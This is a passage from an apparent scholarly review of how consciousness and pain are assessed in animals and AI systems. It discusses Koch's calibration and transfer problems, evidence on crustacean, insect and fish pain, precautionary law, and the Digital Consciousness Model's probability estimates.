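Their better reply is that the strategy may already be working in people. Measures of the complexity of brain activity have made successful predictions across sleep, anaesthesia, hallucinatory states and coma. That is good evidence that these measures track something important about human consciousness, and a reason to try them in other mammals. It is much less support for using them in an octopus. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam is less hopeful,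 and argues that repeatedly refining measurements and testing theories both face serious challenges when applied to consciousness.

### When tests agree for the wrong reason

Michel argues that if two very different procedures keep giving the same results, the best explanation is that both detect the same thing. Bayne and colleagues similarly argue that different tests are less likely to share the same errors. Both arguments depend on how different the tests really are.

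Showing the global effect and following a spoken instruction to imagine playing tennis both require someone to pay attention to sounds and remember them for several seconds. If the two tests agreed in every patient, they might equally be detecting consciousness or just attention and short-term memory, and testing more patients of the same kind wouldn't show which.

Agreement between measures can even come from how people understand a question. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel argues that researchers often overlook whether a procedure measures what they intend it to, using the Perceptual Awareness Scale as his example. If people took both a visibility scale and a confidence scale to be asking how sure they were, their answers would match closely, but both scales would be measuring confidence.

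To find an error that two tests share, researchers need people who have either consciousness or the suspected confounder, but not both. If the suspected confounder is memory, they can test people with a severe memory impairment who can still describe what they are seeing. If these people fail both tests, the tests miss consciousness when memory is poor, and their agreement in other patients is weaker evidence about whether those patients are conscious. This check relies on people describing their experience. Researchers could show that two tests given to an octopus both depend on memory, but they would have no description of its experience to compare with the results.

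### Koch on calibration and transfer

The difficulty is greatest for AI systems. In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Koch (2026) divides it into two problems that people often treat as one.

Koch uses "calibration" in a narrower sense than Michel. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which she gives a 0.3 probability of rain. A forecast can be very uncertain and still be well calibrated, so Koch objects to forecasts about AI because nobody can check them, not because they are uncertain.

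Suppose one researcher gives each of 100 AI systems a 0.05 probability of being conscious, and another gives each 0.6. If the first is well calibrated, about five of the systems are conscious, and if the second is, about 60 are. Both may have applied Bayes' rule correctly. We could find out which researcher is closer only by counting the conscious systems, and we have no independent method for doing that.

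Koch applies this to the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines experts' judgements about which indicators an AI system has with assumptions drawn from theories. Its results can be consistent with those inputs, but nobody can compare them with known cases. Michel's approach doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers could improve thermoscopes because they already had some reason to trust their sensations in ordinary cases, but Koch says AI has no independently established conscious systems and no generally accepted contrast between conscious and unconscious ones.

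Researchers can't use AI systems to learn how strongly an indicator supports consciousness, so they rely on what they have learned from people and animals. Koch calls the resulting difficulty the transfer problem. Suppose theorists agreed about consciousness, had thoroughly validated an indicator in patients, babies and animals, and knew that conscious animals were eight times as likely to have it as non-conscious ones. The likelihood ratio in AI systems could still be 1, meaning that conscious systems were no more likely to have the indicator than non-conscious ones, if engineers build the feature into machines whether or not it brings any experience with it.

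To use the indicator in AI, researchers need what Koch calls a bridge assumption, an assumption about which aspects of the link between the indicator and consciousness should also hold in machines. Computational functionalism can provide one, but researchers would still have to show that a particular machine performs the right computations, not just something that fits the same loose description. A workspace theorist who says that Phua's four memory slots aren't a real workspace is making this distinction.

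Koch says consciousness in biological systems is at least partly "anchored" by converging evidence. This is true of people and plausible for other mammals, but doubtful for bees and snails, so both of his problems arise for them as well. A bridge assumption is easier to defend for these animals than for AI because they share some evolutionary history with us, but the difference is one of degree.

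### Comparing biological, hybrid and digital systems

Koch suggests making the bridge assumption partly testable by extending the strategy of Bayne and colleagues. He thinks that a single line from biological to digital systems is too simple, and compares systems in several respects:

| Respect | What can vary | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Physical realisation | What carries out the computation | Living neurons or electronic circuits |
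| Causal organisation | How the parts are connected and affect one another | A brain's wiring or a standard computer design |
| Dynamic regime | How activity unfolds and adapts over time | Continuous change or separate steps |

A brain organoid, for example, is biological but lacks a brain's normal organisation, while a simulation based on an animal's wiring diagram keeps much of the organisation but runs on electronic hardware. Some of the necessary technology exists. Kagan and colleagues connected lab-grown cortical neurons to a simulated game, and Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain. Koch cites both projects as evidence that researchers can build or model systems while keeping some features fixed and changing others, not as evidence that either system is conscious.

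If two indicators rise and fall together in animals, and anaesthesia or damage to a particular circuit reduces both, researchers could look for the same pattern in neurons connected to a computer, in brain-like hardware and in a digital simulation, applying a comparable disturbance to each. If the indicators stopped changing together when the material changed, the case for applying them to AI would be weaker. Workspace and complexity markers conflicted in Phua's agents, which is a warning sign of this kind.

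If the pattern stayed the same in every system, the indicators would have passed a necessary test, but Koch says this still wouldn't show that they track consciousness in machines. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on being a living organism, a sufficiently accurate digital simulation could reproduce every relationship between the indicators, and respond to every disturbance as the animal's brain did, without having any experiences. Researchers would see the same stable results as if it were conscious.

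By Bayes' rule, stable results could support the bridge assumption much less than unstable results would count against it. Suppose a researcher gives the assumption a probability of 0.5. She expects stable results with probability 0.95 if it is true, and with probability 0.8 if it is false, because good engineering would reproduce the pattern anyway. Stable results would raise her probability only to about 0.54, while unstable results would lower it to 0.2. These figures are invented, and someone who thought stability was unlikely without consciousness would learn more from finding it. But she would need a reason to think so, and she couldn't get one from the comparisons, because none of them includes a machine that researchers already know to be conscious or not.

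## Missing and conflicting evidence in animal studies

Animal researchers often lack good experiments, which are a more basic need than known cases to check their markers against. An animal can score low on a list of markers because it lacks them or because nobody has looked for them properly. The review of crabs, lobsters and shrimps by Birch and colleagues contains examples of four situations that can lead to a low score.

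| Situation | Example | What we learn about the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tested for it and didn't find it | Shore crabs didn't learn to avoid a shelter where they had received electric shocks | The crabs may lack the ability, or the task may have been too hard |
| Nobody has tested for it | No study has traced the nerve pathways from these animals' nociceptors to their integrative brain regions | Nothing |
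| Researchers tested for it badly | A study reported training 21 of 30 shore crabs to look for food in a beam of light, but apparently had no control group | Very little |
| The results conflict | Prawns groomed an antenna after researchers put acid on it, but three other species didn't when another laboratory tried this | It depends on why the results differ |

In the shelter experiment, Magee and Elwood put each crab in a tank with two shelters, one of which gave it shocks. A screen divided the tank during training, so the crab could reach only one shelter at a time. When 66 crabs later had a free choice, 36 went to the safe shelter and 30 to the one that had shocked them, which is close to chance. Offered the choice again, 29 of 61 chose the safe shelter.

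Birch and colleagues leave open whether shore crabs can learn to avoid harm, because the crabs had to remember where they had received a shock and use that memory in a tank that no longer had a screen. There is also evidence that honeybees find it harder to learn about stimuli they meet one after another than about stimuli they meet together.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a species lacks an ability when a species with the ability would usually pass the test. Suppose, using invented figures, that we start with a 0.8 probability that shore crabs have the ability, and that a species without it would fail 95 per cent of the time. If a species with the ability would pass only half the time, a failure lowers our probability to about 0.68. If it would pass 95 per cent of the time, a failure lowers our probability to about 0.17. A failure on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that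 the ability is missing.

### The scores of octopuses, crabs and insects

Birch and colleagues assign a confidence level to each of their eight criteria for each group of animals. "Very high" means there is no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means the evidence convinced the team but left some doubt, and "medium" means the team has concerns about its reliability. "Low" means there is little evidence either way, and "very low" means the evidence is seriously inadequate. Only the top two levels count towards the score, so a missing point doesn't mean the team thinks the animal fails the criterion.

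Octopuses meet seven criteria, and the team has medium confidence about the eighth, motivational trade-offs. Their high rating for valuing a painkiller depends on a single study, in which Crook injected eight octopuses with acetic acid and seven with salt water. The octopuses injected with acid began to avoid the chamber they were in after the injection, although they had previously favoured it. They then came to prefer a chamber where they had received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The octopuses injected with salt water didn't change their preferences.

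True crabs, which include shore crabs and edible crabs, meet five criteria. Penaeid shrimps, a family that includes the farmed king prawn, meet one, and caridean shrimps meet two. The report's conclusions describe the evidence for caridean shrimps as "substantial", but two criteria count only as "some" evidence under its own scheme.

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. Adults in two orders, one containing flies and mosquitoes and the other cockroaches and termites, met six criteria, more than true crabs did. Adults in three other orders met three or four, and adult beetles met fewer. In the table, which combines the two reviews, "unsettled" means that researchers have neither established a criterion with high confidence nor shown it to be absent.

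| Group | Criteria met | Unsettled | Shown to fail | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | 1 | 0 | Very strong |
| Adult flies and mosquitoes | 6 | 2 | 0 | Strong |
| Adult cockroaches and termites | 6 | 2 | 0 | Strong |
| True crabs | 5 | 3 | 0 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | 4 | 0 | Substantial |
| Adult bees, butterflies and crickets, with their relatives | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 | 0 | Substantial |
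| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | 5 | 0 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | 5 | 0 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | 6 | 0 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | 6 | 0 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | 7 | 0 | Unknown |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 7 | 0 | Unknown |

Octopuses score six points more than penaeid shrimps, but the shrimps are not known to fail any of the criteria that account for the difference. The same is true of every other gap in the table. If the settled results hold, further research could leave penaeid shrimps on one point or raise them to eight. Birch and colleagues say that the amount of evidence for each group largely depends on how much attention it has received, and that scientists have barely studied penaeid shrimps and nautiluses. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Optimism about Measuring Animal Feelings*, make the same point about understudied animals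 in general.

Shrimps might not do as well as octopuses even if scientists studied them equally. Scientists may have kept working on octopuses partly because the early results were impressive. The column of zeros also reflects how hard it is to show that an ability is absent, since researchers can usually attribute a negative result to an unsuitable test. And some studies are too small to detect an effect, as Yeates (2022) notes in *Ascribing Sentience*.

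Even a score of one can involve a lot of inference. No one has studied whether nautiluses have nociceptors, but Birch and colleagues are highly confident that they do because other molluscs with much simpler nervous systems have them. Decapods get their point for nociceptors mainly because insects have these receptors and several crabs and lobsters have related genes. These inferences are reasonable, but they mean that two animals can share a point without both having passed a test.

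Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, write that the more criteria an animal meets, the more likely it is to feel pain. This is a fair way to interpret new evidence about one species, but a misleading way to compare the widely studied fruit fly with a beetle that hardly anyone has tested.

Age causes a similar problem. Birch and colleagues reviewed evidence only from adult animals and said little is known about when the nerve networks involved in pain develop. Gibbons and colleagues assessed young insects separately. Young flies, young cockroaches and caterpillars in their last stage met three or four criteria, while the young of the other orders met fewer.

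A young cockroach looks and lives much like a small adult, so the adult evidence is a reasonable guide to it. A maggot has a different body and way of life from a fly, and its nervous system changes a great deal before it becomes one. Farmers raise black soldier fly larvae and mealworms, which are beetle larvae, for animal feed. Most of these insects never become adults, so the high score for adult flies may not apply to them.

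### Acid tests on trout

The evidence can also be unclear for animals that scientists have studied for decades. In *Do fishes have nociceptors?* (2003), Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle recorded from receptors on the heads of anaesthetised rainbow trout and classed 22 of the 58 they found as nociceptors. They also injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of conscious trout. These fish breathed faster, rocked from side to side, and took about twice as long to start feeding again as fish injected with salt water. Those given acid also rubbed their lips against the gravel and tank walls.

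In related experiments, trout given morphine as well as acid rocked and rubbed less. Sneddon and her colleagues also lowered an unfamiliar object into the tank. Trout normally keep away from new objects, but trout injected with acid paid this one much less attention, and morphine partly restored their caution.

When Newby and Stevens later repeated the acid test on trout, they reported no rocking or rubbing and no loss of appetite. Stevens also co-wrote *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates* (Diggles and colleagues, 2024) with 19 others, including Key, who argues that fish need a cortex to feel pain. The paper calls on legislators to insist on scientifically validated measures of welfare, and warns that laws based on weaker evidence could have harmful side effects.

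One of the two disputes is about whether acid reliably makes trout behave in these ways. The laboratories may have got different results because they used different strengths of acid, handled the fish differently or used different tank designs. They could test whether the effect is reliable by agreeing on a procedure in advance and having observers score the videos without knowing which fish had received acid.

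The other dispute is about what the behaviour would show if it were reliable, and more replications wouldn't settle it. Each result has an explanation that doesn't involve pain:

| Finding | Explanation in terms of pain | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster breathing and slower return to feeding | The injection hurts | An unconscious stress response, or a damaged mouth |
| Rocking | The fish is distressed | The acid or the handling upsets its balance |
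| Rubbing the lips | The fish is trying to relieve the pain | A reflex directed at the irritated spot |
| Less rocking and rubbing after morphine | Morphine relieves the pain | Morphine blocks the damage signal, or makes the fish less active |
| Less caution about a new object | Pain takes up the fish's attention | The acid makes the fish generally unresponsive |

Of these results, the one with the new object best supports the view that fish feel pain, because a reflex at the mouth wouldn't change how a fish reacts to something across the tank. The effect of morphine also counts against the idea that the drug merely makes fish sluggish, since a sluggish fish should become less likely to avoid the object. But damage signals might interfere with a fish's attention without the fish feeling anything. Mason and Lavery found that rats without a forebrain also attend to their injuries, so the rubbing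 adds little evidence of pain even if the result replicates.

Sneddon has also reported that zebrafish injected with acid left the part of the tank they normally preferred for a bare part with lidocaine in the water. This is closer to the evidence critics ask for, because the fish gave something up to get the drug. It would be more convincing if other laboratories replicated it, and if the fish had to do more than return to a place where they had previously got relief.

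### Shocks and acid in crustaceans

Robert Elwood's laboratory in Belfast produced much of the evidence about pain in crustaceans. In one experiment, Barr, Elwood and others put hydrochloric acid or sodium hydroxide on one antenna of each prawn (*Palaemon elegans*). The prawns groomed and rubbed that antenna rather than the other. They did this less if the researchers had first applied benzocaine, a local anaesthetic.

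The effect of the anaesthetic is hard to interpret because the prawns seemed to dislike it. Of the 72 prawns given benzocaine, 37 flipped their tails, a defensive movement, while none of the 72 given seawater did. The prawns may have groomed less afterwards because the benzocaine dulled the sensation, or because they were already tired from flipping their tails.

Puri and Faulkes then tried acid and alkali on two other shrimp species and a crayfish, and saw no grooming or rubbing. They also recorded from nerves in the crayfish's antennae and found no consistent response to either chemical. These results are some evidence that these animals don't detect extreme pH with their antennae. In a later study, the crayfish nerves did respond to water at 60°C, though the experiment couldn't show whether the receptors respond only to dangerous heat.

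Puri and Faulkes used different species, so they didn't directly repeat the prawn experiment. *Palaemon elegans* might react to acid even though the other species don't. If so, we shouldn't use the prawns' behaviour as evidence about shrimps and crayfish in general. The 2021 report describes the failed replication under two of the eight criteria and cites it as a reason for having only medium confidence about the effects of drugs on shrimps, although Diggles and colleagues imply that the report glossed over it. The final grades, which are what most readers will remember, don't show the disagreement.

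Elwood's best-known experiments concern how hermit crabs choose shells. If a crab puts up with a stronger shock to keep a better shell, it may be weighing the shock against the shell's value.

| Experiment | What happened | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers raised the voltage until each crab left its shell | Crabs left good shells at 17.7 volts on average, and poor ones at 15.0 | The result is statistically significant only on a lenient test |
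| They gave every crab 8 volts | 4 of 33 crabs left good shells, and 8 of 22 left poor ones | The numbers are small and the result only just significant |
| They added the smell of a predator to the water | More crabs stayed in their shells, even at 25 volts | A strong smell of food had the same effect |

In the first experiment, the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they had predicted. If the shell had no effect, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 0.0465, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The more usual two-tailed test, which counts differences in both directions, would have given 0.093.

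The two kinds of shell also have different shapes, so the wires might have touched the crabs more closely in the poor shells and given them a stronger shock. Magee and Elwood pointed this out, and it was one reason they tried smells instead. But crabs that smelled a predator left their shells at the same average voltage as crabs that didn't. And a crab that stays in its shell whenever it smells something strong may not be weighing one danger against another.

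Together, the experiments are modest evidence of a trade-off. The results of both shell studies fit Elwood's prediction, but the same flaw could explain both, so the second adds less than an independent confirmation would. Birch and colleagues have only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs, which seems fair. A larger study could settle the question by using shells that have the same shape but differ in some other way that matters to crabs.

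Drugs also give inconsistent results. Héctor Maldonado's group at the University of Buenos Aires found that morphine made one species of crab react less to electric shocks, and saw no sign that the drug affected the crabs' ability to move. But when Barr and Elwood gave morphine to shore crabs, the crabs went limp. Maldonado's group also failed to reproduce its own result in another species. The drug might reduce something like pain in some crabs and merely weaken others, or the doses might not have been comparable.

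The Buenos Aires group provided better evidence of learning. Crabs that had received shocks in a lit chamber took longer to enter it a day later. Stress alone might make crabs avoid light, so the group gave other crabs the same shocks in the dark. Those crabs were quicker to enter the lit chamber, which suggests that the first crabs had learned where the shocks happened. Crabs fed in the lit chamber entered it sooner than crabs fed in the dark one, so a general reluctance to walk after a shock can't explain all the results either.

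### Walters on stronger evidence

Better experiments of this kind would answer many of the complaints about crustaceans, but they wouldn't satisfy the neurobiologist Edgar Walters. In *Strong inferences about pain in invertebrates require stronger evidence* (2022), he objects that an animal can meet most of the proposed criteria without any clear link to conscious suffering. Even if every laboratory agreed that crabs learn to avoid shocks, someone would still have to connect that kind of learning with pain.

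It can be reasonable to want stronger evidence of pain for invertebrates than for rats, because people start out more confident about rats. This is a possible reply to a defender of the criteria, who could say that Walters is asking for more than anyone asks of mammals. Birch and colleagues point out that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, and few people demand further proof that rats feel pain. Suppose we want to be 90 per cent sure before saying that an animal feels pain. If we begin with a probability of 0.8, as we might for rats, we need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, but if we begin with 0.1, as we might for an invertebrate, we need a ratio of 81.

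So the demand for stronger evidence depends partly on a low prior, and anyone who makes it has to defend that prior. A crab's brain is very different from ours, which is a reason to use a lower prior than for a rat, but it isn't obviously a reason to go as low as 0.1. Walters's objection also applies mainly to strong conclusions, and it doesn't show that the present evidence should leave our confidence unchanged.

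### From a few species to a whole group

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all decapods and cephalopods, as well as vertebrates. Scientists have tested very few of the roughly 15,000 decapod and 750 cephalopod species for any of the eight criteria. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, by the same team as the 2021 review, describes the Act as legally recognising these animals as sentient.

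Birch and colleagues defend this step by comparing it with how we treat vertebrates. Much of the evidence about mammals comes from the laboratory rat, and nobody thinks the law should protect rats but leave out mammals that scientists haven't studied. If the team had graded every decapod species separately, most would have been "unknown". Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich (2024) argue in *Near and Dear?* that evolution tends to preserve traits that greatly help animals survive, and that the capacity for pain is plausibly one of them. So good evidence about one species can be enough for its close relatives.

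The comparison with mammals overlooks the fact that we are sure at least one mammal species, humans, feels pain. When we infer that an obscure mammal feels pain, we can extend that conclusion. For other decapods, we have to extend it from crabs, and we aren't sure that crabs feel pain. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that crabs are sentient, and that penaeid shrimps have a 0.8 probability of being sentient if crabs are and 0.1 if crabs aren't. The probability that the shrimps are sentient is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.52. If the link between the two groups is weaker, so that the 0.8 becomes 0.5, the probability falls to 0.34.

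The strength of the link depends on how similar the animals are in the ways that matter, and decapods vary a lot. Crabs seem to combine information from different senses mainly in the hemiellipsoid bodies of the brain, while lobsters and crayfish rely more on the accessory lobes. This variation isn't a problem if all that matters is that the animal combines the information somewhere. Penaeid shrimps are on a separate branch from all the other decapods in the review, and they are the only ones for which the team has low confidence even about integrative brain regions.

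The score of five for true crabs combines results from several species, so it already involves some generalisation before the question of the law arises. The most convincing evidence of learning comes from *Neohelice*, the crab that Maldonado's group studied, while the evidence that crabs protect their injuries comes from shore crabs and edible crabs. The review doesn't identify any one species that has clearly met all five criteria. Combining results is fine if the species are alike, but the morphine experiments suggest that they differ in at least one relevant way.

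Pooling results like this can also favour positive findings. If one species in a group passes a test convincingly, researchers credit the whole group. If another species fails, they can say that this species is different or that the test was too hard. To treat the two results evenly, researchers would need to say in advance how similar two species must be for a result from one to count as evidence about the other, and apply that rule to failures as well as successes.

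Among its reasons for including every decapod, the team says that a law covering caridean but not penaeid shrimps would confuse people, and that a law covering only the best-studied groups would depend on which animals scientists happen to have found convenient to study. These are good reasons for drafting a law broadly, but they don't make it any more likely that a penaeid shrimp can feel pain.

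### What to presume when evidence is missing

Researchers and lawmakers still have to decide how to treat untested animals. Traditionally, they have presumed that an animal isn't conscious until the evidence shows otherwise. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (Sebo, 2026) suggests two reasons: scientists may worry more about wrongly announcing a discovery than about missing one, and policymakers may want to keep using animals in ways that would be hard to justify if the animals were conscious.

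Andrews wants to reverse the presumption and treat all animals as conscious. Mike Dacey instead argues that no hypothesis should be the default, which he calls "evidentialism". Elliott Sober thinks that false positives and false negatives are both bad, and that we can reduce them by not committing ourselves in advance.

For an animal that nobody has tested, the conclusion depends on the default assumption. According to Yeates, a UK government advisory committee gave cephalopods the benefit of the doubt in 1992 but wanted more evidence before doing the same for decapods. Yeates also points out that British rules from 1993 and 2006 protected some cephalopods in laboratories or during transport, but the main Animal Welfare Act of 2006 didn't. The Act can't have rested on less published evidence than the 1993 rules, so the difference must have come from how people used the evidence.

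Presuming nothing about whether an animal is conscious still requires a prior in Bayesian terms, even though it sounds like the most neutral choice. That prior can't be 0.5 for every untested animal, because an untested monkey is surely a better candidate for consciousness than an untested sponge. A sensible prior would be based on what we know about the animal's relatives and nervous system. Dacey and Sober can accept this, because they object only to giving one answer an advantage that doesn't come from evidence.

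The presumption that all animals are conscious covers sponges, which have no neurons. Sebo describes other possible defaults, such as presuming that everything alive is conscious, or everything with a nervous system. Andrews would need to explain why the presumption should cover all animals and only animals. If the reason is that animals move around and respond flexibly to the world, then the presumption depends on flexibility, which most sponges have very little of.

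Her proposal is easier to defend as a way of organising research. Sebo distinguishes the hypothesis that best fits the evidence from a "working hypothesis", which scientists adopt because it leads to useful experiments. Someone who assumes that crabs have experiences might ask which kinds they have, and design a test that a sceptic would not have thought of. Sebo also warns that people may mistake the working hypothesis for a discovery. The results of an experiment based on the assumption that crabs are conscious support that assumption only if they would have been less likely had crabs not been conscious.

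### When precautions are due

Birch separates the question of when to protect an animal from the question of whether it is conscious. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017), he proposed that lawmakers protect a whole order of animals once good experiments have found one credible sign of sentience in any of its species. Decapods form a single order, so one such finding in one species of crab would be enough to protect all 15,000 decapod species. The 2021 report's threshold of five criteria is much more demanding, but it also leads to protection for untested species.

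One experiment on one crab is far too little evidence for believing that every decapod is sentient, but a rule that protects them all on that basis is easier to defend. Protecting a shrimp that feels nothing wastes some money and effort, while failing to protect one that feels pain may leave it, and billions like it, to suffer badly. People often take precautions against things they think probably won't happen, such as a house fire.

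Shrimp farms in many countries cut off or burn the eyestalks of breeding females to make them produce eggs sooner. Birch and colleagues say there is little evidence either way about whether penaeid shrimps are sentient, but they are highly confident that the practice poses a severe risk to the animals' welfare if they are. They consider a British ban a reasonable precaution, partly because it would cost little. As far as they know, neither of Britain's two hatcheries uses the practice.

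British law doesn't always allow this reasoning. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, ministers can extend protection to an invertebrate only if scientific evidence satisfies them that it is "capable of experiencing pain or suffering". This seems to require them to believe that the animal can suffer, not just to take the possibility seriously. Birch and colleagues advised the government that decapods and cephalopods met this requirement. But an animal could meet five criteria and still probably not be sentient, as Fischer and colleagues accept. A minister who accepted this could think that crabs deserve protection but doubt that the Act allows it.

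The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Andrews, Birch and Sebo launched in April 2024, states that there is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds. For all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapods and insects, it makes the weaker claim that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience. It adds that when there is a realistic possibility, it is "irresponsible to ignore that possibility" in decisions that affect the animal.

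The first two claims are about evidence, and the third is about ethics. Someone who thinks Sneddon and Elwood's experiments are weak could still sign the declaration, because one can think fish and crabs probably aren't conscious and still accept a realistic possibility that they are. Diggles and colleagues could also accept that possibility and still object to particular laws, since the declaration calls for considering the risks to an animal's welfare but doesn't specify which precautions to take.

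The declaration sets no minimum probability for a realistic possibility. It puts trout, octopuses and beetles in the same category, although the evidence about them is very different. This makes agreement easier but leaves practical decisions open. Chittka and Gibbons, in *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*, estimate that people kill at least a trillion insects a year for food and animal feed. Two people who both see a realistic possibility that insects feel pain could disagree completely about what to do if one puts the probability at 0.3 and the other at 0.001.

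## Combining many markers into one probability

A researcher needs a rule for combining the results of a set of insect experiments into a probability such as 0.3 or 0.001. The simplest rule is to count the markers. Counting works if every marker is equally strong evidence and none repeats what another has already shown. Suppose the prior probability of consciousness is 0.2, which is odds of 0.25, and each marker has a likelihood ratio of 2. An animal with any three markers then has odds of 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or a probability of about 0.67.

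When markers differ in strength, a researcher can weight them by multiplying the odds by each marker's likelihood ratio. Suppose one animal has five weak markers, each with a ratio of 1.2, another has two strong markers, each with a ratio of 4, and nobody has tested either animal for anything else. The weak markers multiply the odds by about 2.5, and the strong ones by 16. From the same prior of 0.2, the first animal ends up at 0.38 and the second at 0.80, although the first has more markers.

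### Markers that repeat one another

Weighting doesn't remove the second condition. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the markers are independent, which here means that once we know whether a system is conscious, finding one marker doesn't change the probability of finding the others. If they aren't independent, the ratio for each new marker has to take account of the markers already found:

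combined ratio = LR(first) × LR(second, given the first) × LR(third, given the first two) × ...

In Irvine's example, an animal that learns to dose itself with a painkiller has also shown associative learning. Once we know about the self-dosing, the associative learning is certain whether or not the animal is conscious, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

The table starts from a prior of 0.2 and five markers that each have a ratio of 2 when considered alone.

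| How the markers are related | Combined ratio | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 32 | 0.89 |
| After the first, each has a ratio of only 1.2 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| The last four repeat the first | 2 | 0.33 |

A researcher who wrongly assumed the markers were independent would report 0.89 in all three cases. More experiments on the same five markers wouldn't correct the mistake, because they would test whether the animal has the markers, not how the markers are related.

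Dependence between markers can also make their combination stronger evidence. Suppose that two markers are each found in 80 per cent of conscious species and 40 per cent of non-conscious species. If the markers were independent, finding both would give a likelihood ratio of 4. But if 70 per cent of conscious species and 10 per cent of non-conscious species have both, the ratio is 7. This is why Dung wants researchers to check whether markers occur together.

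### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined far more markers than any of the lists for animals contains. Most of the team works at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model has four layers.

| Layer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 206 | Being made mainly of carbon compounds; trace conditioning; judging in advance whether it will succeed at a task |
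| Subfeatures | 70 | Shifting focus as a task changes |
| Features | 20 | Attention; intelligence; similarity to living things |
| Stances | 13 | Global workspace theory; analogy with living organisms |

A stance is a view about which features are evidence of consciousness and how strong that evidence is. Some stances are scientific theories, while others are more informal. On the "person-like" stance, for example, a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

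Experts estimated the probability that a system has each indicator. The team then ran the model hundreds of times, each time with a set of indicators generated randomly from these estimates. If the experts' average for an indicator was 0.8, the system counted as having it in about 80 per cent of runs.

In each run, the model uses the indicators to update the probability that a system has certain general features, and then the probability that it is conscious. For example, a system that shifts its focus when its task changes is more likely to have the general feature of attention. The attention schema stance treats attention as strong evidence of consciousness, so the probability of consciousness rises under that stance. The link between the indicators and attention starts out the same for every stance, but the link between attention and consciousness varies. The model ignores any indicator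 the experts didn't judge, so an untested ability doesn't lower the result, whereas it does lower an animal's score on a list of criteria.

The team set the strength of each link by making two judgements. "Support" is the likelihood ratio, or how much more common a feature is in conscious systems than in non-conscious ones. "Demandingness" is how rare the feature is in non-conscious systems. The team rated each in words on a nine-point scale, then converted the words into numbers.

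| Support | Demandingness | Ratio if the feature is present | Ratio if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Overwhelming | 45 | 0.1 |
| Weak | Overwhelming | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Strong | Strong | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Weak | Weak | 1.2 | 0.88 |

Surprisingly, weak support in the second row ends up as stronger evidence than strong support. On the team's scale, weak support starts as a ratio of 1.5, but the conversion multiplies support by 8 when a feature is overwhelmingly demanding, which raises the final ratio to 9.8. Shiller and colleagues explain that this reflects an intuition that highly demanding features should count for more. But a likelihood ratio already accounts for how rare a feature is in non-conscious systems, so the multiplication seems to count that rarity twice.

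These conversions strongly affect the results. When the team reduced the nine-point scales to five points, the result on the workspace stance fell from about 0.80 to 0.4 for humans and from about 0.57 to 0.3 for chickens, although nothing about either species had changed.

### The results for four systems

Shiller and colleagues gave every system a prior probability of 1/6. They then combined the 13 stances, giving more weight to those that 13 consciousness experts rated more plausible.

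| System | Who judged the indicators | Median probability | Range across stances | Printed likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | The team | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 16 experts, 6 of whom answered every question | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | The team | 0.006 | At most 0.03 | 0.05 |

The printed ratio for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and replied from a fixed script, is 0.05, which doesn't match its probability of 0.006. A prior of 1/6 is odds of 0.2, and a probability of 0.006 is odds of about 0.006, so the ratio should be 0.006 / 0.2, or 0.03. Rounding the probability up to 0.01 first would give the printed 0.05. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA is therefore somewhat stronger than the printed ratio suggests.

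The figure of 0.08 is the first version's result for older language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The team excluded the reasoning models that followed. Newer systems would probably score higher on indicators of intelligence, which could raise the result on some stances, but they would score no higher on being made of carbon compounds. In August 2026, The Economist published an interactive article that, according to Shiller and colleagues, uses the same model and indicators with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. The new process can't overcome Koch's objection that there are no known conscious machines against which to calibrate such outputs.

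For the 2024 language models, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness on four stances and lowered it on nine. The highest probability, 0.57, came from the stance that treats complex cognition as evidence of consciousness. The lowest, 0.02, came from the analogy with living organisms and from a theory that ties consciousness to electromagnetic fields. Chickens did well on the stances where language models did badly, with their best result coming from the stance that emphasises controlling a body in pursuit of goals and their worst from higher-order theory.

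The single figures don't show most of this disagreement. They are also medians across all the runs, but someone unsure which stance is right needs an average weighted by her confidence in each, as in the earlier calculation for computational functionalism. The four stances on which the evidence favoured consciousness in language models have about 30 per cent of the total weight. Even if three of them were barely above 1/6 and the other nine stances were all as low as 0.02, the weighted average would be about 0.10. The true average must be at least that high, so the ratio of 0.43 overstates the evidence against consciousness in these models.

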